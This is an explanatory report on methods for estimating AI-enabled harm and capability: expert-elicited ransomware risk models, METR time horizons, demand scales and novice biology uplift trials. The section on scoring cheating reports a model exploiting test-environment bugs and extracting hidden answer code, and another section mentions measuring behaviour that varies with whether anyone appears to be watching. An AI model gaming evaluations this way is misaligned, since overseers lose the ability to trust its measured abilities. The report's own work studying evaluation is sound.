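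In practice, experts use the score mainly to judge how advanced the AI is. The team converts the score into the hardest task that the AI can solve and asks experts to infer its broader abilities from that. This conversion is approximate because a real model may not solve the tasks in the assumed order of difficulty. Any two models that solve every task also get the same estimate of harm, however much they differ.

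### Asking experts what a score means

SaferAI first tried the expert step in a pilot, which covered a single stage of an attack on a large company. Forecasters in another study had estimated a 25% chance that a criminal group creates working malware without AI. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how high this chance would be if the group had an AI model and a given Cybench task was the hardest the model could solve.

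The team invited 20 experts in cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted and seven finished the two-hour online workshop. It followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts make private estimates, discuss them and then revise them, without having to agree. The experts worked in two separate groups and, for each of five tasks, had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

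The team discarded some answers because two experts had misunderstood the question. Five people have published answers for every task, three in Group A and two in Group B. Their average final estimates were:

| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A | Group B | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
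| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models available in early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. They call the method promising and suggest using the results for "indicative" estimates about later models.

Every individual answer for the hardest task was at least 11 percentage points away from the combined average of 58%. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model that can solve such puzzles. Group B thought that competition puzzles are a poor guide to real malware development, because the puzzles are tidy and isolated and real development is messy. Members of each group nearly agreed after discussion, and one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had changed what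 they were judging. The study therefore provides closer to two opinions than five. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

Both groups in the pilot had the same information about the AI but disagreed about whether puzzles are evidence about real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more such puzzles won't help, and recommend tests closer to the real activity.

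The later cyber study gave experts more time. The team approached 43 experts and recruited nine, who estimated ten factors of the small-business ransomware model at five levels of AI ability. Each expert gave 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a value three times lower than it.

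This was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, answer as five invented experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that human experts had also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the overall increase in harm were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

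Murray and colleagues note that the AI estimates resemble those of the more conservative human experts. Replacing the experts with a model therefore appears to settle the dispute between Groups A and B in favour of Group B, but it adds no evidence about which group was right.

One objection is that experts, human or simulated, supply most of the answer. SaferAI replies that no data link benchmark scores to real attacks, that the nuclear industry also relies on structured expert judgement, and that only this approach can be applied to AI that doesn't exist yet. The last point is the strongest, since an uplift study can't test a future model. That justifies asking experts but doesn't show that their numbers are reliable. The protocol can reduce overconfidence and misunderstanding, but it can't make up for the fact that nobody has the relevant experience.

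### From estimates to a distribution of damage

In the final step, a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's stated ranges, and multiplies the values. Using one expert at a time keeps each expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers with a 5% success rate and another expects 200 with a 15% success rate. Multiplying each expert's estimates gives 5 and 30 successful attackers, an average of 17.5. Averaging each factor separately would give 150 attackers with a 10% success rate, or 15 successful attackers.

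For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the baseline is 10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The simulation based on AI estimates gives these figures:

| | Most likely damage per year | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI of October 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
| AI that solves both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

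The upper end of the range for the AI of October 2025 is about 200 times the lower end. Some of that uncertainty also affects the baseline, so the relative increase may be easier to estimate than the absolute amount. The range reflects only uncertainty about the average. The method doesn't model rare, extremely costly attacks separately, and Murray and colleagues think it probably underestimates harm where such attacks account for much of the total.

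In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The team also found a statistical cause, which is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with mean

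$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6},$$

where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are here the lowest and highest possible ones. Suppose the most likely loss is $1 million and the baseline range is $0.5 million to $9.5 million. The mean is $2.3 million. An estimator who keeps the same most likely loss but gives a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million lowers the mean to $1 million. Expected harm falls by 57% even though the estimator never claimed that attacks would do less damage.

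Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and ask readers not to treat them as forecasts or base decisions on the exact numbers. They think the results are more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. But the ranges affect some scenarios more than others and can change how the scenarios rank, which weakens that claim too.

### Checking the estimates against real losses

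The cyber report compares its ransomware model with recorded losses only once, for the baseline. In the model, ten groups of ten people together collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If about 3,000 people do this work and earn similar amounts, the total is $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported $813 million for 2024.

This check has some value because it could have failed. The team calculated the model's average ransom of $550,000 by multiplying a survey figure of $106,000 by about five, because the mean ransom demand in an earlier survey was five times the median. Another source supports the higher figure. If they had used $106,000 instead, the same calculation would have given about $120 million.

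However, ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage per attack, and recovery costs account for the rest. The check also isn't fully independent, because Chainalysis was one source for the assumption that 30% of victims pay. Most importantly, the check doesn't involve AI, so it can't show whether a higher benchmark score leads to more harm.

SaferAI responds to the shortage of data by making predictions that later data could contradict. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions for future uplift studies and compare their models with security companies' records of attacks. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no such rise appears, they would count that as significant evidence against the model.

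Smaller predicted changes will be hard to check. Murray and colleagues give the example of a ransomware model predicting that, once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per group will rise enough for security companies to notice. In the published AI estimates for small businesses, attempts rise from 200 a year to 250. The human estimates may show a larger rise, but a 25% change would be easy to miss in this field. In the surveys the team used, average ransom payments rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another. Attackers and defenders are also changing their methods as AI improves, so even a visible rise would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability.

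### When the factors affect one another

Multiplying the stages' separate probabilities gives the wrong answer if success at one stage changes the chance of success at the next. If two stages each have a 50% chance but almost everyone who passes the first also passes the second, the overall chance is close to 50%, not 25%. SaferAI therefore asks experts for the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before. This works if attackers can reach a stage only by completing all the earlier ones. Experts must still think conditionally, which is difficult when an attacker repeats the same stage several times.

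The method doesn't account for links between the main factors. Murray and colleagues point out that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, and leave this for future work. In the invented example, AI made success 1.6 times as likely. If the number of attackers rose in the same proportion, from 100 to 160, expected harm would be $192 million instead of $120 million.

The models leave out some factors that would reduce the harm. They exclude any response by defenders, on the grounds that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities, because people can still get around the safeguards on leading models.

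### Compared with stopping at a capability threshold

Most company frameworks avoid these problems by requiring safeguards once a model reaches a given capability level, without estimating the harm. Murray and colleagues object that capability is only a source of risk. Ziosi and colleagues, who include a SaferAI researcher, likewise find that safety practices for advanced AI often don't fit established risk management.

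In the invented example, a threshold based only on the chance of success can miss harm that comes from additional attempts. Suppose a company requires safeguards for any model that raises an attacker's chance of success above 7%. A model that raises it to 8% and leads to 15 attempts a year crosses the threshold. A model that leaves it at 5% but lets attackers make 24 attempts a year does not cross it, even though expected harm is $120 million in both cases. A risk model would also estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents. With the first model, halving the number of attempts would prevent $60 million of harm, and returning the chance of success to 5% would prevent $45 million.

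The SaferAI models can't yet make that comparison for a real AI system's safeguards, because they assume that attackers can bypass those safeguards. Murray and colleagues say they could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access. Until they do, the models don't show how much a developer's safeguards reduce the risk, a weakness the researchers also criticise in threshold frameworks.

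A threshold also needs far fewer inputs than a risk model, and another evaluator can repeat the test behind it. But a risk model can help evaluators decide what to measure next. In the cyber models, all four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Better hacking benchmarks would mainly improve estimates of the chance of success. Much of the uncertainty would remain without better data on attackers and losses.

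## Measuring task difficulty: human completion time and demand scales

SaferAI ranked hacking puzzles by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty in a similar way for a wider range of software work. It expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for two hours.

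### Why METR uses human time

To forecast when models will be able to do a task, evaluators need to know how hard it is before any model can do it. They can't learn this from current models' success rates, because all the tasks that every model fails look equally hard. But people can already do many of these tasks, so METR can measure how long they take. Human completion times also make sense to readers who have never seen the tests, because most people have a rough idea of what a two-hour job involves.

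The time horizon has also risen fairly steadily. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. Both trend lines use the same estimates for the three earliest models, which makes their agreement slightly less impressive.

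Large errors in the human times don't necessarily change the growth trend. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of three, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. A forecast of when models will reach a given horizon would be off by $\log_2 3\approx1.6$ doublings, or about ten months at that rate. Errors that affect only the long tasks are more serious because they change the apparent speed of recent progress.

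### How the curve works

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times, and uses estimates for the other tasks. The current suite has about 230 tasks that take humans from one second to more than 20 hours. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure.

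METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\big),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. This has the same S-shape as the usual statistical model of capability, with $\ln h$ as the ability and $\ln t$ as the difficulty. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. It also reduces the weight of similar tasks, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated ones.

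Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$t_p=h\left(\frac1p-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

METR's original estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Since $1/0.8-1=1/4$, the slope is

$$\beta=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)}\approx0.58,$$

or about 0.41 for each doubling of task length. Each doubling therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. These two horizons determine the whole curve.

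| Human time for the task | Success rate on the curve |
| --- | --- |
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 11% |

The figure for 8-hour tasks is a reasonable reading of the data, although few tasks are that long, but the figures for 7-second and 167-hour tasks are not reasonable readings. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so the 167-hour figure depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

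The 99% horizon depends on that shape too. METR points out that a curve with only two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the whole curve. To see how much this matters, METR counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better.

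Comparing two models shows how misleading the 99% horizon can be. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calculated its 99% horizon as around 36 seconds. Taken literally, the two models' curves imply that Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon is nearly five times as long, would fail more than twice as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a 36-second task. It is much more likely that the curves are wrong for such short tasks.

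METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than its whole suite contains. This agrees with the rule of three, by which zero failures in 300 independent trials gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could succeed on more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

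### Choosing a success rate

At a success rate of 50%, $1/p-1$ equals 1, so the horizon is $h$ whatever the slope. This makes 50% convenient for tracking progress, but it isn't necessarily the right choice for forecasting what people will do with a model.

Suppose a company wants an agent to carry out 20 tasks in a row with nobody checking. If the agent is 80% reliable on each task and failures are independent, it completes all 20 only 1% of the time. At 99% reliability, it does so 82% of the time. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to detect. An attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a success can use a much less reliable agent.

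Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed in all six attempts on only 1.6% of tasks ($0.5^6$). So tasks of about the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for the model. Trying again would help an attacker only on the tasks with mixed results.

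METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. They may, but the similar rates are weak evidence for this because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. When METR tested alternative statistical models, giving every AI model the same slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information.

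### What human time leaves out

#### The kind of work

Applying the method to other kinds of work can give very different horizons. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on reading the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a five-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 3 to 7 minutes on those tasks. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

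Epoch AI gives an example in the other direction. Researchers measuring time horizons on chess in the early 1990s would have credited computers with horizons of hours or days. This estimate relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time, but the exact figures don't affect the conclusion that a horizon measured on one kind of work is a poor forecast for another. METR has, however, found similar exponential growth in several domains.

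Task length is also a poor guide to model success on some software work. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each with the price the client paid. METR expected price to roughly track an engineer's hours, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success. METR doesn't know why. Prices may depend on a client's budget or urgency as much as on the work, in which case the result is weak evidence about human time. But it shows that a sensible measure of a task's size can fail to predict whether a model will complete it.

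METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most work, with clear success criteria that a computer can check. In real projects, maintainers sometimes reject code that passes automatic tests. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or contractor two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

#### Errors in the times

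The human times are rough. METR estimates that about 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that about 80% of its estimates for untimed tasks are within a factor of 4. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, which inflates the best models' horizons. When METR tried to correct for this, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 25% to 40%, depending on the details of the correction, but METR warns against relying on those numbers.

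By contrast, excluding failed human attempts makes the measured task lengths shorter. Epoch AI notes that people succeeded in only about half of their attempts at one-hour tasks. METR leaves failures out of its times because many had irrelevant causes, such as boredom or a lack of the right expertise. If it instead counted a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, the measured lengths would rise.

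#### Unequal steps

Multiplying human time by ten may not make every task harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but the relation was almost a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian's fit also predicted held-out data better than the straight-line fit did.

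This complicates any comparison of past and future progress. METR estimates that models' time horizons took 21 months to grow from 4 minutes to 40 minutes, and then 14 months to grow from 40 minutes to 12 hours. Most of the earlier growth was in the region that Fithian found nearly flat. If the estimates are roughly right, the recent acceleration is larger when measured by difficulty than it looks on METR's chart. But horizons in the flat region are hard to estimate precisely, because a slight improvement in a model can move its horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

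### How to score a model that cheats

The horizon also depends on what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

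| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The highest result is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings. Even if horizons double every four months, that is about 18 months of progress.

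Each rule for scoring cheating biases the estimate differently. Counting cheating as failure underestimates capability if the model could have done the task honestly, because the score then partly reflects the model's propensity to cheat. Counting it as success credits the model with work it may be unable to do. Discarding the attempts is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't do, and it probably cheats more when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

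The outcome being forecast can help decide which rule to use. A forged result is a failure if the forecast is about whether companies will get working software from a model. If the concern is that an agent will get around its restrictions, the same exploit is evidence of a dangerous ability, and evaluators should record it separately from ordinary failures.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. The time-horizon test therefore contributed little to the assessment it was meant to support.

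### Forecasting from the trend

METR's researchers defend the long-run trend more strongly than the figure for any one model. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on such results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to check a prediction against figures this uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. She had extended the long-run trend from Opus 4.5 and added a little for possible acceleration. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

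The estimate for Opus 4.6 doesn't establish that by itself. At one doubling every 196 days, a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5 should have had a horizon of a little over 6 hours. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes that value. In May, METR announced that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody could have used them to check Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours.

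Small differences in the assumed doubling time matter more over longer periods. A working month of 167 hours is about five doublings beyond Opus 4.5's horizon. Models would reach it in a little under three years at 196 days per doubling, or in about 20 months at four months per doubling. Forecasts that let the doubling time itself shrink are even more sensitive to their assumptions. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's well-known model, changing the parameter that controls this shrinkage can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

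The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. Most human projects that last for months involve other people, but METR's tasks are for one worker. A three-year horizon could mean that a model needs as much guidance from a manager as an employee does, or that it needs none. Combining independent parts into a longer task doesn't test a longer horizon, since a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks.

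METR updated its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

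Longer tasks let METR measure better models, but they weaken one of the original reasons for using human time. Few people will spend weeks on a test task, particularly if they can't use AI, so METR has to estimate how long the new tasks take people instead of timing them. Tasks such as designing a useful evaluation are also impractical to score automatically.

### Recording several features of a task

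Human completion time doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard for a model. GPT-5 consistently succeeds at some two-hour tasks and fails at others, so its measured time horizon depends on which tasks a tester picks. Test designers also tend to pick tidy tasks, which are easier to build and score, and developers can train models on similar ones. The measured horizon therefore likely overstates the length of ordinary work tasks that a model can complete.

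OpenAI's internal data suggest that the type of task can matter more than its length. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded in October on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied much more by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These types of task may also differ in length, which could explain part of the gap.

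Besides human completion time, evaluators could record other features of each task, such as the labour cost, the calendar time, what someone would pay for the result and how much help a person gave the AI. In its original study, METR scored tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features they had, such as an environment that changes during the task, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Evaluators can test which features predict success, then examine the tasks where the predictions are worst to find features they missed.

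Using more features to measure difficulty requires many more tasks. Eight features with only two values each allow $2^8=256$ combinations, more than the number of tasks in METR's suite. A portfolio of features is also harder to apply outside the test, because most people can guess how long a job takes but few could describe their work on eight scales.

The combined cost of human and AI labour is a promising alternative to human completion time as a single measure of task difficulty. If an engineer spends three hours at $100 an hour and uses $60 worth of AI, the task costs $360. Evaluators could then let people work with AI as they normally do and include projects that need several people. An expert's hour would also count for more than a beginner's.

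A measure of difficulty should stay the same as models improve, but the cost of AI labour keeps falling. Evaluators could fix the costs at a given date and build a new set of tasks later, although comparing the two sets would require a further adjustment. The SWE-Lancer result is also a reason to be cautious about measures in dollars, even though it concerned what clients paid and not what the work cost.

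### Demand scales

A more systematic version of the portfolio rates every task on the same list of mental demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use 18 rubrics, which are written rules for assigning a level. The scales cover several kinds of knowledge as well as demands such as logical reasoning, attention, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. The method works roughly as follows:

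1. A language model reads each test item and rates how much of each ability it requires. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to select smaller sets of test items, had GPT-4o give each item a level from 0 to 5 on each scale.
2. Evaluators run the AI system on the rated items and see how its success changes as each demand rises. This gives the system an ability level on every scale.
3. They train an *assessor*, a separate program that predicts from a new item's demand levels whether the system will succeed. The assessor also takes into account how easy the item is to guess.

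Demand scales can distinguish between tasks that take people the same amount of time. For example, proving a short theorem and calming an angry customer might each take a person half an hour. The theorem would rate high on logical reasoning and low on understanding other minds, while calming the customer would rate the reverse. A system that is strong in logic but weak in social understanding would probably succeed only with the theorem, but a forecast based on human time alone would give it the same chance on both tasks.

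Zhou and colleagues report that the assessor has high predictive power for individual items it hasn't seen, including items from new tasks and new benchmarks. Predicting these results is harder than predicting an average score on familiar material, and closer to what a user needs to know before handing over a job. As in Chan's proposal, though, the assessor predicts one test result from others.

The ratings come from the rubrics, not from success rates, so a task's level doesn't change when someone adds another AI system to the comparison. But a language model assigns the ratings, and its mistakes may be systematic. If it misses a hidden difficulty because it can't solve the task itself, it will underrate some of the hardest tasks, which matter most for forecasting new abilities.

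### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason for measuring difficulty separately from performance. It argues that capabilities and propensities are *dispositions*, properties defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because a hard enough blow would break it. To measure fragility, an engineer varies the force and records how often such glasses break.

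They write the equivalent for an AI system as

$$p(v\mid\pi,\theta),$$

the probability of a behaviour $v$ given the context $\pi$ and the system's own properties $\theta$. An evaluator keeps the system fixed, changes one feature of the context at a time and records how the probability changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if several features matter.

The formula is the same for capabilities and propensities, but the relevant features of $\pi$ differ because a capability is a response to difficulty and a propensity is a response to incentives. To measure arithmetic capability, where $v$ is a correct answer, the evaluator might vary the number of steps, the number of digits and how often a digit carries over. To measure a system's tendency to give forbidden instructions, the evaluator might vary how well the user justifies the request, how desperate the user seems and whether anyone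 appears to be watching.

The two kinds of feature are not fully separate in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating may be an example, because a harder task lowers the chance of honest success and may also increase the incentive to cheat. An evaluator who varied only difficulty and recorded only success would then measure the two effects combined.

#### The objection to averages

Voudouris and colleagues object to treating an average benchmark score as a measurement of ability. They compare it to judging the temperature of tea with eight unrelated indicators, such as a piece of chocolate that may melt and a hand that may flinch. If five of the eight react, the "temperature" is 62.5%. Hotter tea tends to produce a higher figure, but the figure also depends on which indicators someone chose, and it cannot measure temperatures outside their range.

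An average score also doesn't show how success changes with difficulty. Suppose two systems both score 60%. One succeeds on every problem with up to six steps and fails on all longer ones, while the other succeeds 60% of the time at any length. On a job made up of ten-step problems, the first would always fail and the second would still succeed 60% of the time. Plotting success against the number of steps would show this difference.

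An average is still a good forecast when the test is a random sample of the target use. OpenAI's deployment simulation works this way, and it doesn't need a theory of why a model misbehaves. The objection to averages applies to forecasts for conditions nobody has sampled, such as a new kind of user or a task beyond the range tested so far.

#### The objection to item response theory

Item response theory is the family of statistical models behind the usual capability curve. It assigns an ability $\theta_j$ to each system $j$ and a difficulty $b_i$ to each item $i$, and researchers usually estimate both from the same table of successes and failures. Voudouris and colleagues call this circular because an item is difficult if systems fail it, and a system is able if it succeeds on items that others fail. The estimates don't explain what makes an item hard, so researchers can't use them to predict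 the difficulty of a new item before any system has tried it.

They also object that adding or removing other AI systems changes a system's measured ability. This objection is only partly convincing. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of success depends only on the difference $\theta_j-b_i$, so if the model fits the data, changing the group of systems may move the zero point of the scale but should leave the predictions much the same. The problem becomes serious when different items are hard for different systems, which is often the case for AI models with different training.

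None of this rules out the mathematics itself, as Voudouris and colleagues accept. An extension called the linear logistic test model replaces each item's separate difficulty with a weighted sum of features that researchers choose beforehand:

$$b_i=\sum_k\eta_k q_{ik},$$

where $q_{ik}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in item $i$ and $\eta_k$ is how much that feature adds to the difficulty. The model can then give a difficulty for an item that no system has attempted.

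METR's method also avoids the circularity, because it measures human time independently of AI performance and fits each model separately. However, it provides less of the causal explanation that Voudouris and colleagues call for, because the time a person needs doesn't itself make a task hard for an AI. Long tasks tend to have many steps, unfamiliar code or late feedback, and human time is a useful measure only as long as it rises with whatever makes the AI fail.

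#### Which features of the context matter

Nobody yet knows which features to put into $\pi$. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that there is no mature theory of what makes a mathematical problem or a cyberattack hard for a language model, or of which cues make deception most likely. They regard finding this out as the main scientific task, and point out that early thermometer makers made progress with mistaken theories of heat. Their arithmetic and forbidden-instructions examples are illustrations, and they report no experiments on them.

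Even defining the behaviour is harder than the formula suggests. Voudouris and colleagues introduce the forbidden-instructions example as a measure of honesty under pressure, but a system can give forbidden instructions without saying anything false. The example therefore measures compliance, and mapping that response in more detail would not show whether the system lies.

The choice of features matters most for dangers that evaluators can't safely test. Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring how a system performs on harmless tasks that share the relevant features with a dangerous one, then extending the resulting curve to the dangerous task, much as engineers estimate how much load a material can bear without breaking every piece. This could be very useful for assessing biological weapons risks, where a full test would itself be dangerous. However, it requires evidence that the shared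 features determine success on both kinds of task and that the curve keeps its shape beyond the tested range. Extending a curve can fail badly even on ordinary software tasks, as the absurd 99% horizons show.

A forecast would still need the weights $w_c$, and the choice of features affects those too. An evaluator who never thought of a user's desperation as a relevant feature would not vary it in the tests or look for it in the traffic.

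## Where test scores and real tasks disagree

SaferAI's experts disagreed about whether success at hacking puzzles is good evidence about real attacks. One way to settle such a dispute is to measure the same risk at two points on the path to the outcome, as medical researchers do when they compare a surrogate endpoint, such as a heart-rhythm reading, with survival. Few such comparisons exist for AI, but there are some in biology and software.

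### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies tested whether language models help novices with biology that someone could misuse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave people questions and programming problems at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a laboratory, where people worked on tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

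| | Computer study (Zhang) | Laboratory trial (Hong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 10 people from non-STEM backgrounds, who did many tasks each, and 47 from STEM backgrounds, who typically did one | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience |
| Comparison | Internet search, with or without language models | The same |
| Models | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | The leading OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models of mid-2025, including those three |
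| Time allowed | Up to 1.5 to 13 hours per task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Main measure | Accuracy across eight benchmarks | Completion of three core tasks (the preregistered primary endpoint) |
| Result without models | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Result with models | Over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. They give an odds-ratio confidence interval for it, and the arithmetic confirms this reading. An accuracy of 5% means odds of $0.05/0.95\approx0.053$. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%. A 4.16-fold rise in accuracy itself would have given 21%. Novices with models were therefore right about three and a half times as often as novices without them.

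On a virology troubleshooting test, models raised novices' average score from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the 22.2% that experts scored without models. The comparison favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. On one long design task, models gave no clear benefit. Everyone doing that task had received the key published paper, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that models help most when people have to find the information themselves.

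#### What so few completions can show

The laboratory result is too imprecise to rule out that the models helped. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more completions in the group with models would have turned that 21% reduction into an 18% increase. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

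The trial still provides evidence about very large effects. Its interval excludes a 3.5-fold increase like the one in the computer study, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

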